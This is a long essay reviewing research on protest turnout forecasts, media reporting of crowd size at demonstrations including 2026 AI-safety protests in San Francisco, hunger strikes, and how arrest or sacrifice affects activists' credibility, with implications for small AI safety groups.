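| Own side's turnout: share who expected to attend, in percentage points | −6.1 | 5.8 |
| Opposing side's turnout: willingness to attend, in standard deviations | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Asterisks mark standardised effects significant at the 5 per cent level. In relative terms, AfD supporters became about 15 per cent less likely to expect to attend, and counter-protest supporters 23 per cent more likely. The two standardised effects differ by 0.32, with a standard error of about 0.10 (z = 3.2), so chance is a poor explanation for the contrast.

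Intentions are easy to state, so Hager and colleagues also asked respondents to send a photograph of themselves at the protest. Few did so in Berlin and none in Erfurt. The changes in Berlin were in the same direction as those in stated intentions, but the increase among counter-protesters was significant only at the looser 10 per cent level, and the decrease among AfD supporters was not significant even at that level.

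Hager and colleagues think a large crowd attracted one side and deterred the other because the counter-protesters had stronger social reasons to come. They knew more people who had protested before and were more likely to think of protests as fun. Berlin's clubs held a procession with electronic music and the Erfurt counter-protest included a free concert by pop stars, while the AfD offered speeches. Counter-protesters could also expect more approval. In a national survey about the Berlin events, 43 per cent of people said they would praise the counter-protesters and 24 per cent said they would scorn them, compared with 20 and 54 per cent for the AfD's protesters. The researchers had not registered these explanations in advance, and it is hard to distinguish between them with data from only two cities.

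If they are right, an AI safety group can't assume from its supporters' politics alone that they will behave like either side. Announcing a good turnout would help a group more if its members are friends and enjoy its events, and less if its possible recruits expect ridicule, because a larger protest makes it more likely that somebody they know will hear about it.

### The climate strike

The second German study looked at adults, most of whom had not committed themselves to a movement. The climate movement Fridays for Future, which school students had led until then, explicitly invited adults to its strike on 20 September 2019. In *Free-Riding for Future*, Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert (2021) surveyed 1,510 adults in Berlin, Hamburg, Munich and Cologne three times: about two weeks before the strike, in the days just before, and in December. They asked respondents what percentage of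 the others surveyed would attend.

Before the strike, the researchers told a random two thirds of the people in the study what share of respondents had been planning or inclined to go (32 to 37 per cent, depending on the city). Compared with the control group, people who had underestimated that share raised their forecast of attendance by about 4 percentage points, and people who had overestimated it lowered theirs by about 5.5. From these shifts, Jarke-Neuert and colleagues estimated that each extra percentage point of expected attendance made a person 0.67 points less likely to attend, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.3 to 1.1 points.

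A 4-point rise in expected attendance would reduce a person's own chance of attending by about 2.7 points, which is a large effect given that only 11 per cent of the sample went. Without the random element, the researchers would have drawn the opposite conclusion, because people who expected a high turnout were slightly more likely to attend. Enthusiasts probably assume that others share their enthusiasm, which makes high expectations look like a cause of attendance.

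Universität Hamburg's *Local Protests Increase Reach* (2023) gives two explanations from Perino, one of the researchers. Some people dislike crowds and packed trains, and others stay at home if they think the protest will get enough attention without them. He advises organisers not to exaggerate the turnout they expect. The university also sees the result as support for holding many local protests instead of a single huge one.

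In the first survey, before the strike, about 35 per cent of people planned to attend or leaned towards it, roughly three times the share who later reported going. If people behave similarly elsewhere, an online experiment that measures only willingness to join will overstate recruitment.

### Why the two effects can both be real

Evidence from other countries is just as mixed. Jarke-Neuert and colleagues cite a similar experiment in Hong Kong, in which expecting a higher turnout also made students less likely to take part. But they also cite research on Chilean school students in 2011, who were more likely to skip school on national protest days when others in their network did. In Africa, the spread of mobile phones helped people to mobilise during economic downturns, and the pattern suggests that they joined because people around them were joining.

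Lohmann's example of a revolt that needs at least three of ten people offers one way to reconcile these findings. If each of the other nine has a 5 per cent chance of joining, one person's participation is decisive about 6 per cent of the time. That rises to 31 per cent if each has a 22 per cent chance of joining, but falls to 2 per cent if each has a 60 per cent chance. So higher expected turnout encourages a person to join while the group looks likely to fall short, and discourages them once it looks likely to succeed without them.

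The goal therefore matters as well as the size of the crowd. Thirty people may already be enough to hand over a letter, so a thirty-first can reasonably stay at home. But thirty people are so far from enough to halt the development of advanced AI that news of a larger crowd should make anyone who reasons this way more likely to join. Jarke-Neuert and colleagues cite a consistent theoretical result by Mehdi Shadmehr, that free riding dominates when a movement's goal is modest and coordination dominates when it wants to overthrow the entire status quo.

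### What this means for a group of thirty

Neither German study tested whether people would join a protest of thirty. The lowest turnout forecast in Berlin and Erfurt was 1,000. The climate researchers asked about percentages of people in large cities, and in a city with a million adults, one percentage point is 10,000 marchers. Leuschner's protest of ten is much closer in size to an AI safety picket, but she asked politicians whether they would listen, so her study doesn't show whether members of the public would join.

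Free riding is probably less of a problem for a small group. Hager and colleagues suggest that it is most common in movements with widespread support, rather than small fringe ones. They also mention that people may turn out from a sense of duty if they fear that tasks will otherwise be left undone. In a group of thirty, a member's absence is easy to notice. These reasons apply mainly to people who already belong. A stranger has no such duty, and may find thirty people who all know one another harder to approach than an anonymous crowd.

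Newcomers may also react more strongly than regulars to turnout forecasts. Among AfD supporters, a forecast of high turnout reduced willingness to attend by 0.4 standard deviations in people with little protest experience, but by only 0.08 in experienced protesters. Organisers' announcements may therefore have the most effect on the people whose attendance would be most informative to an official.

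If a group promises a large crowd in the hope of attracting one, turnout could fall well short of the promise. Suppose thirty people would come if it predicted thirty, but it predicts sixty. About 37 would come if its supporters responded like the German counter-protesters, and about 25 if they responded like the AfD's supporters. Either way, an official or journalist who had heard the prediction would see a shortfall of more than twenty people. PauseAI had such a shortfall outside Google DeepMind.

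Growth may be safer to advertise. *A novel momentum-based intervention sustains real-life participation in a social movement* proposes that people who see a movement growing and making progress are less inclined to free ride, because growth suggests that taking part has an effect and that others are doing their share. A group that went from two people to sixty can truthfully report a thirtyfold increase, which sounds more attractive than a turnout of sixty, but the group has to keep growing to keep making this kind of claim.

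Wouters observes that studies of protest and public opinion typically begin when a researcher notices an impressive mobilisation and a survey happens to be under way. A picket of thirty attracts no such attention, so very small protests are unlikely to be studied this way, and the published research overrepresents larger ones.

A small group could not easily run the experiment on its own supporters either. Suppose 5 per cent of the people it invites normally come, and a higher forecast would raise that share by 23 per cent, as it did among the German counter-protesters. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, the group would have to invite about 12,500 people, giving half of them the higher forecast and half the lower one. About 700 of them would turn up if the higher forecast worked that well.

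## Do journalists treat low turnout as a sign of a fringe cause?

People who were not at a protest usually learn its size from a journalist, who can present a turnout of thirty as a promising start or a flop, or report the number without comment. *Debating Empirical Questions on the Internet*, an article about rival crowd estimates for two rallies in Washington, describes a common view that a small turnout implies "a cause lacks broad appeal". Columbia Journalism Review's *How many really marched in Hong Kong?* (2019) calls crowd size "a marker for energy around a cause", which is closer to intensity than to breadth. But a journalist can hold either view without expressing it in the coverage that readers see.

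### How Belgian television reported turnout

*Less than expected?* (Wouters and Van Camp, 2017) examined whether journalists treat turnout like any other fact in the news or play it down in a way that marginalises protesters. It compared the turnout given on national television news, the police count, and the turnout the organisers expected for each of 428 demonstrations in Brussels between 2003 and 2010.

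There was little to no evidence that journalists marginalised demonstrations in how they reported turnout. They most often presented turnout as a fact, and as contentious in only 10 per cent of cases. They did not systematically understate the size of demonstrations or simply repeat the police count.

Organisers' and police estimates of a crowd can differ widely. For the June 2019 march in Hong Kong against an extradition bill, the organisers estimated more than a million people and the police 240,000. At an anti-racism march in Brussels, the organisers counted more than 10,000 people and the police about 2,100, yet Belga headlined its report *Hundreds march against racism in Brussels*, which implies fewer than either count. That headline doesn't contradict Wouters and Van Camp, because their finding is about coverage as a whole, and some journalists may understate a crowd while others exaggerate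 one.

Journalists also need a source for crowd figures. Fagstein writes in *Tens of thousands* that the Montreal police stopped publishing crowd estimates because people accused them of bias, which left many reporters dependent on organisers with an obvious motive to exaggerate. Wouters and Van Camp's result may therefore not hold in cities where the police don't publish estimates.

It is also more reassuring for a march of 10,000 than for a picket of thirty. Even an accurate count will make a picket of thirty look insignificant if readers take a small crowd as a sign of little support. But Wouters and Van Camp also found that turnout got more attention when a demonstration was large, when it led the news, and when the police and the organisers gave very different figures. A picket of thirty rarely leads the news and is easy to count. These results suggest that a reporter will mention the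 number without dwelling on it, unless the organisers had predicted far more people.

To examine what else journalists conveyed, Wouters and Walgrave asked five viewers to score 544 television items about Brussels protests from the same years. Each viewer scored each item from 1 to 5 on worthiness, unity, numbers, commitment and diversity, so an item's total for each quality could range from 5 to 25. The midpoint of the numbers scale represented about a thousand people, and most protests fell below it.

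The viewers usually wrote down the same exact turnout, which suggests that the journalists had stated it. Commitment scores varied much less, and Wouters and Walgrave think journalists rarely mention commitment because they assume that anybody who turns up is committed. The exceptions were extreme or unusual cases, such as hunger strikers whose health was at serious risk or workers demonstrating for the fourth time in four weeks. Reports on a group that pickets once a month may state its low turnout without crediting its persistence.

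Even extreme commitment did not make a small protest look strong. In July 2008, ten asylum seekers occupied construction cranes in Brussels. The viewers gave the news item 21 points out of 25 for commitment but only 5 for numbers, the lowest possible score. They gave it 12 for worthiness because the report concentrated on the police operation and the occupiers' resistance to arrest. Its total of 60 out of 125 was among the five lowest. A perfect commitment score would have raised the total only to 64, still well below the average of 78. This comparison depends on adding the scores, and a viewer who cares mostly about commitment would have ranked the protest much higher.

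Other small protests in the study included ten Rwandan migrants commemorating victims of the genocide and about twenty divorced fathers who wanted to see their children more often. Wouters and Walgrave explain that such protests often reached the news because their issue had suddenly become topical or because the protesters were very disruptive. So journalists who covered a small protest usually had something other than its size to write about, which may help explain why they seldom dwelt on how small it was.

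Television in Brussels is also unusually consistent about stating turnout. ACLED (2023), which collects data on protests and political violence worldwide, calls size "a commonly overlooked aspect" of reporting and considers the available figures too unreliable to record as a separate variable. Even in Brussels, one item about workers protesting against job losses at the chocolate maker Godiva gave no number, although the crowd looked small in the pictures.

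### When a reporter calls a turnout low

Journalists can judge a protest's turnout as well as report it. In Wouters and Walgrave's study, four of the five highest-scoring news items described the crowd as larger than expected. In the study's summaries of the five lowest-scoring items, none described the crowd as smaller than expected, even though one of those protests had only ten people. This is weak evidence, because the total score included points for numbers, so large crowds were bound to dominate the top of the list.

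Newspapers and news sites sometimes mention poor turnout in the headline. The Brussels Times' *Disappointing turnout for Brussels Yellow Vest protest* reported about 250 people, far fewer than the organisers had hoped for, and contrasted them with the much larger movement in France. The Brussels Times' *Low turnout for former anti-vaxxer protest rally* (2023) reported that the organisers almost cancelled after announcing that they would not go ahead with fewer than 400 people. The comparison with expectations favoured a Catalan demonstration in Brussels, where El Nacional (2017) reported 45,000 people after the organisers had predicted 20,000.

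In all three cases the journalists compared the crowd with what the organisers had hoped for or promised, so a small group can partly protect itself from such headlines by predicting a modest turnout.

A cause can also draw a disappointing turnout without being fringe. The Yellow Vest protesters wanted the government to act on the cost of living, and a reader could easily share that concern while thinking the movement had failed to organise in Belgium. The 2023 headline comes closer to dismissing a cause, because it used the unflattering label "anti-vaxxer" for a rally titled "Together for Freedom". But the label came from the protesters' past opposition to Covid-19 measures, and an editor might have used it for a crowd of 4,000 too.

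Reporters can also judge turnout too early. According to The Nation's *Massive May Day Turnout Highlights Media’s Disconnect From Reality*, Reuters called a May Day protest in New York a "dud" and later described it as "far from being a dud". This mistake is less likely at a protest of thirty people, since a reporter there can see everyone.

### Four protests in San Francisco

Journalists covered AI protests of very different sizes in San Francisco over seven months in 2026. The few hand-picked articles compared below illustrate ways of reporting turnout, but they can't show how common each one is. The comparison covers only headlines, summaries and opening paragraphs, which reach the most readers.

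Stop the AI Race led a march past the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in March, which Campbell (2026) covered in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*. The group marched again in July, and Hunter (2026) documented that march in *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*, a photo essay for the local site Mission Local. Torrez reported on the September rally outside Dreamforce, a conference held by the software company Salesforce, for the television station KTVU. KQED, the region's public broadcaster, covered an October rally outside OpenAI in *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026).

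| Protest and report | Size given | Where the number appears | What the opening explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday 21 March, Campbell | "Dozens" | First word of the first sentence | Protesters want companies to halt work on the most advanced AI temporarily |
| Saturday 11 July, Hunter | "Hundreds" | Headline and first sentence | They oppose a race to build the most powerful AI |
| Thursday 17 September, Torrez | None at first, then "About two dozen" | Start of the later version's summary | In the early version, only that they disapprove of AI |
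| Tuesday 20 October, KQED | "About two dozen" | Second paragraph | They want a pause so that the public and Congress can set rules |

The headline reported turnout for the large march but not for the small rallies. This fits Wouters and Van Camp's finding that journalists pay more attention to turnout when it is high. No headline called any of the crowds disappointing or the cause marginal.

Campbell, Hunter and KQED also did not open by comparing turnout with an expectation, although the organisers had offered one for the July march. Their notice, in Somo's *Stop The AI Race March* (2026), promised "We're going bigger this time!" Turnout rose from dozens in March to hundreds in July, which suggests that they kept the promise, but Hunter's opening mentioned neither the promise nor the earlier march.

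The lack of comparison may have helped the organisers in the autumn, because a drop from hundreds of people in July to two dozen in September, almost nine tenths or more, could have looked like a collapse. But the larger protests took place on Saturdays and the smaller ones on working days, so comparing them without mentioning the day of the week would have misled readers more than making no comparison.

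KQED put the October rally's turnout in context by explaining, right after the number, that the two dozen people in San Francisco had joined activists across 50 American cities and college campuses. If every site had drawn the same number, the total would have been about 1,200. Fifty small crowds are also better evidence of widespread support than one crowd of 1,200 in San Francisco, because the same few dozen local regulars couldn't have attended all 50 events.

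A less sympathetic reporter could have compared the turnout with the size of the coalition behind it and, just as accurately, presented the rally as a failure. The organiser, Irreplaceable, is a non-profit founded in 2026 by climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and national unions. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners, including National Nurses United, the Sunrise Movement and Stop the AI Race. Two dozen protesters is little more than one for each partner, and somebody who knew about the coalition might have expected hundreds.

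The week's other news can also affect how a small protest looks. Two days before the Dreamforce rally, Barmann (2026), in *Tuesday Morning Topline*, told readers of the local site SFist to expect a march. He didn't forecast its size, but mentioned that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had endorsed slowing down the AI race. A concern is hard to present as fringe when the head of one of the companies involved partly shares it, even if only two dozen people turn up. On the evening of the rally, KTVU's second story, *Dreamforce 2026 comes to a close but AI debate rages on* (Kafton, 2026), described AI as the topic on the minds of the conference's attendees, speakers and hosts.

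### What "dozens" hides

Words such as "dozens" and "hundreds" are vague enough to change what a reader infers. For the earlier official who expects 50 people if concern about AI is wide and 20 if it is narrow, a count of exactly 30 lowers a 20 per cent belief in wide concern to 2 per cent. Suppose she reads only "dozens" and takes it to mean anything from 24 to 99. A crowd in that range is almost certain if concern is wide and has a 21 per cent chance if concern is narrow, so the likelihood ratio is

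1 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 4.7

and her belief rises to 54 per cent. The vague word has turned strong evidence against wide concern into moderate evidence for it.

Vague crowd counts can also hide growth. If a group grew from 30 protesters to 90, journalists could write "dozens" both times, and someone who read only the headlines might think the movement had stalled.

Some reports describe the spectacle and leave out the turnout. In August 2026, protesters in hot pink vests marked "AI agent" took balloons into the lobby of OpenAI's office in Bellevue, near Seattle, and sang "Happy Rogue Day to OpenAI". Bishop (2026) put the costumes in the headline, *Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue*, and gave no turnout in the summary, which said the protest had drawn national attention. The costumes may have kept the group's size from being discussed, but they risked making the group look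 less worthy. The negative portrayals that Wouters and Walgrave list from earlier research include protest as a kind of carnival.

### Whether the report explains the cause

Researchers use the term "protest paradigm" for journalists' habit of describing the event instead of the concern behind it. Wouters (2015) explains in *Reporting Demonstrations* that without that context, protests appear senseless to the audience and coverage may do the group more harm than good. He found that Belgian television mostly did cover the issue. Whether coverage explains the issue matters especially to a small group, since a reader who learns only that two dozen people stood outside an office has little besides their number to judge them by.

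By this standard, some small AI protests have had respectful coverage. In 2024, KQED reported on a rally of about a dozen people outside OpenAI. It gave the number first, but explained in the same sentence that the protesters wanted a pause and that governments were about to hold a policy meeting in Seoul. It then described the risks the meeting would discuss. In March 2026, Campbell quoted Michael Trazzi of Stop the AI Race on how to enforce a pause that every company had agreed to. KQED quoted Jeremy Ornstein, one of Irreplaceable's organisers, in October. Torrez's early summary, "disapproval of artificial intelligence", was less helpful because it could describe anybody from an illustrator who has lost work to a researcher who fears extinction. Stop the AI Race's actual demand is much narrower.

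However, the 2026 reports open with what the protesters want, not why they think the danger is real. Irreplaceable's page for the October walkout quotes someone who puts the chance that AI kills all humans above 10 per cent. KQED's opening paragraphs mention guardrails and protest signs about data centres and water. This makes the protesters sound more mainstream, but gives readers no basis for judging whether the most alarming claim is accurate.

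The clearest dismissal of a small AI protest in 2026 was Welborn's suggestion that the panic was manufactured. A larger turnout can't answer that charge, because a critic who suspects that somebody paid for thirty protesters can suspect the same of three hundred.

None of the four articles by Campbell, Torrez and KQED dismisses the cause for its low turnout, but that is not strong evidence that such dismissals are rare. If one in five reports on small AI protests did so, four reports chosen at random would include none 41 per cent of the time, and these four were not chosen at random. They also all came from Bay Area newsrooms, which have more reason than most to take an interest in AI companies. An experiment could avoid both problems. Cristancho and Wouters gave journalists descriptions of asylum seekers' protests that varied in features such as turnout and disruptiveness, and studied how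 these affected their news judgement. Researchers could ask journalists to write up the same AI protest with either 30 or 300 people, to see whether size alone changes how seriously the journalists present the cause.

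## Where has visible sacrifice by a few people persuaded others?

Journalists seldom mention protesters' commitment unless it is extreme, as in a hunger strike, so newspapers hold a long record of hunger strikes by small groups. For *Starving for change*, the sociologist Stephen Scanlan and two colleagues collected cases reported between 1906 and 2004 in the New York Times, The Economist and Keesing's, a digest of world news. They found that hunger strikes were usually small and brief, and that they were "relatively successful" against governments. The tactic appealed to people with little power and few political openings, and helped to mobilise third parties.

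How successful a hunger strike looks depends on what counts as success. Hagesæter's master's thesis at the University of Bergen, *Achieving justice by starvation*, sorted hunger strikes reported in the media into four outcomes: concession, surrender, death and a forced end. The Global Nonviolent Action Database's *California inmates hunger strike to improve prison conditions, 2013* instead scores its campaign out of ten, with up to 6 points for achieving the demands, 1 for survival and 3 for growth. A campaign that wins nothing from its target can still score 4 if it survives and grows.

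Newspapers also miss most hunger strikes. *Characteristics of Inmates Who Initiate Hunger Strikes* (Reeves, Tamburello and colleagues, 2017) found 292 in one American state's prison medical records from January 2005 to September 2015, about 27 a year. Most were short, with 71 per cent lasting three days or less. Many may have been private disputes, but hardly any can have been reported in The Economist.

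Editors probably notice a hunger strike more readily when it wins, so studies based on newspaper reports may overstate how often strikes succeed. If 100 of 1,000 strikes win a concession, and newspapers report 60 of those winners and 90 of the other 900, a researcher who relies on the newspapers will find 150 strikes with a success rate of 40 per cent, four times the true rate. Deaths also distort the record. In *Hunger Strikes by Suffragettes and Irish Republicans, 1909-1923*, Biggs estimates that at least 10,000 Irish Republicans went on hunger strike in that period without dying, and notes that the six who died have had far more attention than all the others together. In the vast majority of hunger strikes, either the prisoner or the authorities backed down.

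Conversely, a low success rate would understate what hunger strikes add if people use them mainly when they have no other means of influence, because they would then be taking on unusually hard cases. Biggs therefore planned to compare strikers with prisoners in the same movements who chose not to strike. The effect of a hunger strike is also hard to separate from that of the protests around it. Scanlan and his colleagues found that hunger strikes become more common when other protests do, so a government that gives way may be responding to those protests.

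### Persuasion and pressure

A hunger striker can influence a decision by persuading people, through the costly signal described earlier, or by putting pressure on officials, who may fear that the public will blame them if she dies. *Hunger Strikes*, an encyclopedia entry, describes both, explaining that strikers suffer in public "to prove dedication" and turn a political dispute into a crisis of life or death.

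The idea that the target of a hunger strike is to blame if the striker dies is very old. *Rules for (hunger-striking) radicals* (Waging Nonviolence, 2013) describes an Irish custom that let a person with a grievance fast against a debtor, who was responsible if the person died. Scanlan gives the modern version in The Nation's *Starving for Justice*, a sympathetic survey of hunger strikes in 2013, saying "No target of protest wants that on their hands." In *The Right to Hunger Strike* (2023), the philosopher Candice Delmas argues that the usual defences of hunger strikers, in which lawyers and doctors call the tactic free speech or bodily autonomy, misrepresent it as noncoercive.

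Biggs has analysed the decisions of prisoners and governments with game theory. A much simpler rule shows what each side can try to change. Let p be the chance that the striker dies, B the damage that blame for the death would do to the target, C the cost of conceding, and F the cost of the further strikes that a concession would encourage. A target that cares only about its own interests concedes when

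p × B > C + F

If p is 0.3, B is 100, and C and F are 10 each, the target faces an expected loss of 30 from holding out and 20 from conceding, so it concedes. Governments have often reduced p instead of conceding. USC Dornsife's *Inmates' hunger strikes take powerful stands against injustice* reports that an American official at Guantánamo Bay told a reporter "We don't want a Bobby Sands", referring to the Irish Republican who died on hunger strike in 1981. The camp began force-feeding its prisoners. If that cuts p to 0.05, the expected loss from holding out falls to 5. Britain's "Cat and Mouse" Act of 1913 served the same purpose by letting the government release starving suffragettes and arrest them again once they had recovered.

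In 1920, after the British authorities released hunger strikers from Mountjoy prison in Dublin, more than 200 internees at Wormwood Scrubs in London began a hunger strike. The government released them too, over the course of a week in May. According to Century Ireland, a history site run by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, the government could not keep its authority if it went on accepting such humiliations, and its policy in Ireland hardened over the summer. Hagesæter likewise found that states learn from earlier hunger strikes how to avoid deaths.

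Officials can give way under pressure without changing their minds, so a concession is poor evidence that the sacrifice persuaded them. Hagesæter also found that hunger strikers were slightly more likely to win a concession in non-democracies. This counts somewhat against the idea that governments concede because voters have been persuaded, but the difference may arise only because newspapers are less likely to hear of failed strikes in countries that restrict the press.

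Most of these strikers were prisoners, which makes B larger because a state that locks people up is clearly responsible for keeping them alive. Someone who fasts on the pavement outside a company's office can go home at any time, so the public may blame her rather than the company. The company can't force-feed her, but it may not need to if the public doesn't hold it responsible.

### One man in Athens and 30,000 in California

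Greek police arrested the anarchist Kostas Sakkas in December 2010 for allegedly belonging to a group that the government considered terrorist. After two and a half years in prison without a trial, he began a hunger strike in June 2013. On 29 June, 6,000 supporters marched through Athens. Syriza, the left-wing opposition party, called for his release. On 12 July, two days after a doctor warned that he was close to death, the government agreed to release him on bail.

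That same summer about 30,000 prisoners in California began a hunger strike, mainly against solitary confinement. Governor Jerry Brown refused to negotiate. The prisoners stopped in early September after two state legislators promised a hearing, and the Global Nonviolent Action Database gave the campaign 0 out of 6 for achieving its demands.

| | Sakkas, Greece | Prisoners, California |
|---|---|---|
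| Demand | Release of one man held without trial | New rules on solitary confinement and other conditions |
| Could the target grant it? | Yes, with a single decision | Yes, but by changing how it ran a whole prison system |
| Sympathetic audience | 6,000 marchers in the capital | Amnesty International and hundreds of health workers |
| Organisation outside prison | Anarchist supporters and a major opposition party | Campaigners, with no movement the governor had to fear |
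| Result | Bail | A promised hearing |

The demand and the outside support probably mattered most. Releasing one man on bail is a small concession, and the government had an embarrassing case to defend. California had held nearly 200 prisoners in solitary confinement for more than a decade, and if officials had conceded, they would have had to admit that a long-standing policy was wrong. They said instead that gangs were behind the strike, which gave the public a reason not to sympathise. The Nation contrasts these prisoners with Palestinians in Israeli jails, whose hunger strikes had a large political movement behind them.

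Two cases can't show which condition was decisive, since Greece and California differed in every row of the table except the target's formal power to grant the demands. But they count against a simple theory that more strikers mean more influence. The Marshall Project's *Do Prison Strikes Work* (2016) reports that an earlier California strike, in 2011, began with 400 prisoners at Pelican Bay, the state's highest-security prison, and grew to 7,000. The 2013 strike began with far more but soon shrank, and by the fortieth day only dozens were still refusing food, well under 1 per cent of those who had started. An official could take that decline as a sign that the strike had collapsed, even if sympathisers saw the remaining strikers as the most determined.

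Sakkas's case also combined sacrifice with numbers, because 6,000 people marched for him. His hunger strike seems to have helped bring them out, and *Starving for change* describes this kind of mobilisation of third parties. Waging Nonviolence's *Palestinian hunger strikes, past and future* (2012) recounts how two Palestinian prisoners, Khader Adnan and Mahmoud Sarsak, also won their release through individual hunger strikes in 2012. All three strikers wanted their own freedom. A demand to halt a line of research would be much harder to grant, even if the person making it were just as determined.

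The Irish hunger strike of 1981 did not persuade the British government, but it increased support for the republican movement. Padraig O'Malley, who has studied the strike, told The Kojo Nnamdi Show (2013) that the prisoners wanted to wear their own clothes and have the status of prisoners of war. Ten men died, and the others called off the strike without winning concessions. Yet recruitment to the Irish Republican Army rose, the international media became much more supportive, and The Nation credits the deaths with turning the party Sinn Féin into a political power. The new recruits probably sympathised already, which would fit Biggs's view that sacrifice works mainly on people who identify with the movement. The change in international coverage is better evidence that sacrifice can persuade outsiders, though the journalists were reacting to ten deaths in a conflict that was already world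 news.

### Do people believe an advocate who pays a personal price?

Experiments avoid the biases of the historical record, but researchers can't ethically ask anyone to starve, so they have studied milder sacrifices, many of them by climate scientists. In *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019) had 3,646 Americans read about a talk by a leading climate researcher. He urged the audience to use less energy and recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax. When asked about his own home, he described a modest one with a low energy bill in some versions and admitted to a large one with a high bill in others.

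On a credibility scale from −1 to +1, the frugal researcher scored +0.51 and the extravagant one +0.07. The same team's earlier experiment, published in 2016, found scores of +0.55 and 0.00. The researcher's way of life had a much smaller effect on support for his policies. Support was about 0.2 points higher on a five-point scale when he was frugal, except for renewable energy, where the difference was not significant. That is 5 per cent of the scale's range, compared with 22 per cent for credibility. So people can come to trust a messenger much more while their support for his policies rises only slightly.

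These results may be more about hypocrisy than sacrifice. The experiment included no researcher who kept quiet about his home, so the gap could be a penalty for the extravagant researcher rather than a reward for the frugal one. A second experiment, with 1,772 people, also suggests this. It described a researcher who had once used a lot of energy and then reformed. He regained his credibility whether he had moved to a smaller house and put solar panels on the roof or had only changed his light bulbs and turned down the thermostat. If the audience had been weighing his sacrifice, the larger changes should have earned him noticeably more credibility.

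Saving energy is also what the researcher was asking others to do. Most hunger strikers aren't asking others to refuse food, so they can't count on the same benefit. Someone who thinks AI companies are dangerous and gives up a well-paid job at one is more like the frugal climate researcher.

### When the advocate accepts arrest

Arrest is a greater sacrifice, and the experiments on it seem to conflict. Ronald Friedman showed 303 psychology students in New York an article by an environmental scientist warning that falling wind speeds would bring dangerous heat. In one version, police had arrested the scientist for civil disobedience. In the others, he raised funds for climate causes or only urged drastic action. Reynolds (2024) reports in *Does climate activism undermine scientific credibility* that students who read about the arrest thought the danger to human life was greater and found the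 scientist no less credible, but were no more likely to say they would act.

Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism*, reused Friedman's description of the arrested scientist and got a much less encouraging result. They recruited 636 Americans, chosen to match the country in age, gender and politics, and had each read about two scientists. One organised street protests, and police had recently arrested her for trying to block trains. The other taught, organised lectures and answered questions about the climate.

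| Rating | Teaches and lectures | Protests and accepts arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility of findings (0 to 10) | 8.15 | 6.71 |
| Expertise (1 to 7) | 6.24 | 5.42 |
| Integrity (1 to 7) | 5.98 | 5.33 |
| Concern for the environment (1 to 7) | 6.19 | 5.96 |
| Hypocrisy (1 to 7) | 1.75 | 2.49 |
| Reader's intention to act (0 to 10) | 6.99 | 6.31 |

The ratings for integrity and concern are the most surprising. These readers thought a scientist who risked a criminal record cared slightly less about the environment than a colleague who stayed in the lecture hall, although the theory of costly signals predicts that taking the risk should make her seem more sincere. The readers may have attributed her arrest to self-importance or love of drama. Or they may have disliked her and rated her lower on everything, which would also explain why they considered her less of an expert.

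The two experiments conflict less than they appear to. All three of Friedman's scientists were advocates of some kind, so he measured the effect of arrest beyond that of advocacy. Thürmer and colleagues compared an arrested activist with a scientist who wasn't an activist. Their readers gave the arrested scientist a credibility score of 6.71, close to the 6.11 that Friedman's students gave, and gave the non-activist 8.15. In a separate experiment with 491 people, Thürmer and colleagues found that attending rallies and writing to politicians, without being arrested, lowered ratings of competence only from 5.65 to 5.44 and had no significant effect on agreement with the message.

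Even readers who described themselves as activists found the arrested scientist's findings less credible than her colleague's, by 0.8 points. The gap among other readers was 1.8 points.

A larger experiment measured opinions of the protesters separately from opinions of their demands. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, showed 2,856 Americans a news article about a protest against offshore oil drilling. The article described either a legal march or civil disobedience that ended in arrests. Depending on the version, an environmental scientist took part, endorsed the protest without joining it, or was not mentioned.

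People supported the activists less and thought them far more radical when police had arrested them, but their opinion of offshore drilling hardly changed. Dablander and colleagues report a Bayes factor of about 8 in favour of no effect. This works like the likelihood ratios used earlier, so somebody who had thought it equally likely that arrests do or don't affect opinion of the policy would now be 89 per cent sure that they don't. The scientist's presence made little difference to anything, including how much people gave to environmental groups out of a prize they might win. Arrests may therefore reduce support for the protesters without reducing support for their demand, but there is no sign here that they increase support for the demand.

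In all of these experiments, police arrested the protesters at blockades or other acts of civil disobedience, so readers may have been reacting to the disruption rather than the protesters' sacrifice. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two further experiments in which people judged disruptive climate activists more immoral than moderate ones and identified with them less. A hunger striker disrupts very little, so people may not judge her the same way.

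### Do drastic acts taint the moderates?

Researchers call the effect of a movement's radicals on its moderates a radical flank effect. It is negative if people associate the moderates with the radicals' behaviour, and positive if the moderates look more reasonable by comparison. The arrested scientist had a small negative effect on her colleagues. People who read about her rated their trust in other researchers in her field at 5.13 out of 7, compared with 5.52 for people who read about the lecturer. The difference was not significant among self-described activists.

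Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, looked for such effects in German news. The moderate group was Fridays for Future, whose climate strikers mostly held authorised demonstrations, and the radical group was Last Generation, whose members blocked traffic and committed vandalism. The researchers collected 2,376 articles and 225,121 reader comments from four left-leaning and four right-leaning outlets. A language model rated how favourable each article and comment was to Fridays for Future, and its ratings agreed well with human coders' ratings.

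Opinion of the moderates could have changed for many reasons, so Mayrhofer and colleagues used coverage of Fridays for Future, the moderate group, as a baseline. They counted a flank effect only where opinion changed differently after coverage of Last Generation than after coverage of Fridays for Future.

Over 30 days, the effect of coverage on readers' comments depended on the outlet's politics. At left-leaning outlets, ten extra articles about the more radical group, Last Generation, raised the odds of a more favourable comment about the moderate Fridays for Future by 7 per cent, while ten extra articles about Fridays for Future lowered them by 10 per cent. At right-leaning outlets, coverage of Last Generation lowered the odds by 5 per cent and coverage of Fridays for Future raised them by 4 per cent. Because changes in odds can seem bigger than they are, the table converts them into the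 share of comments that were not hostile to Fridays for Future, starting from the average over the whole period.

| Outlets | Average share | After ten more articles on Last Generation | After ten more articles on Fridays for Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 40% | 41.6% | 37.5% |
| Right-leaning | 12% | 11.5% | 12.4% |

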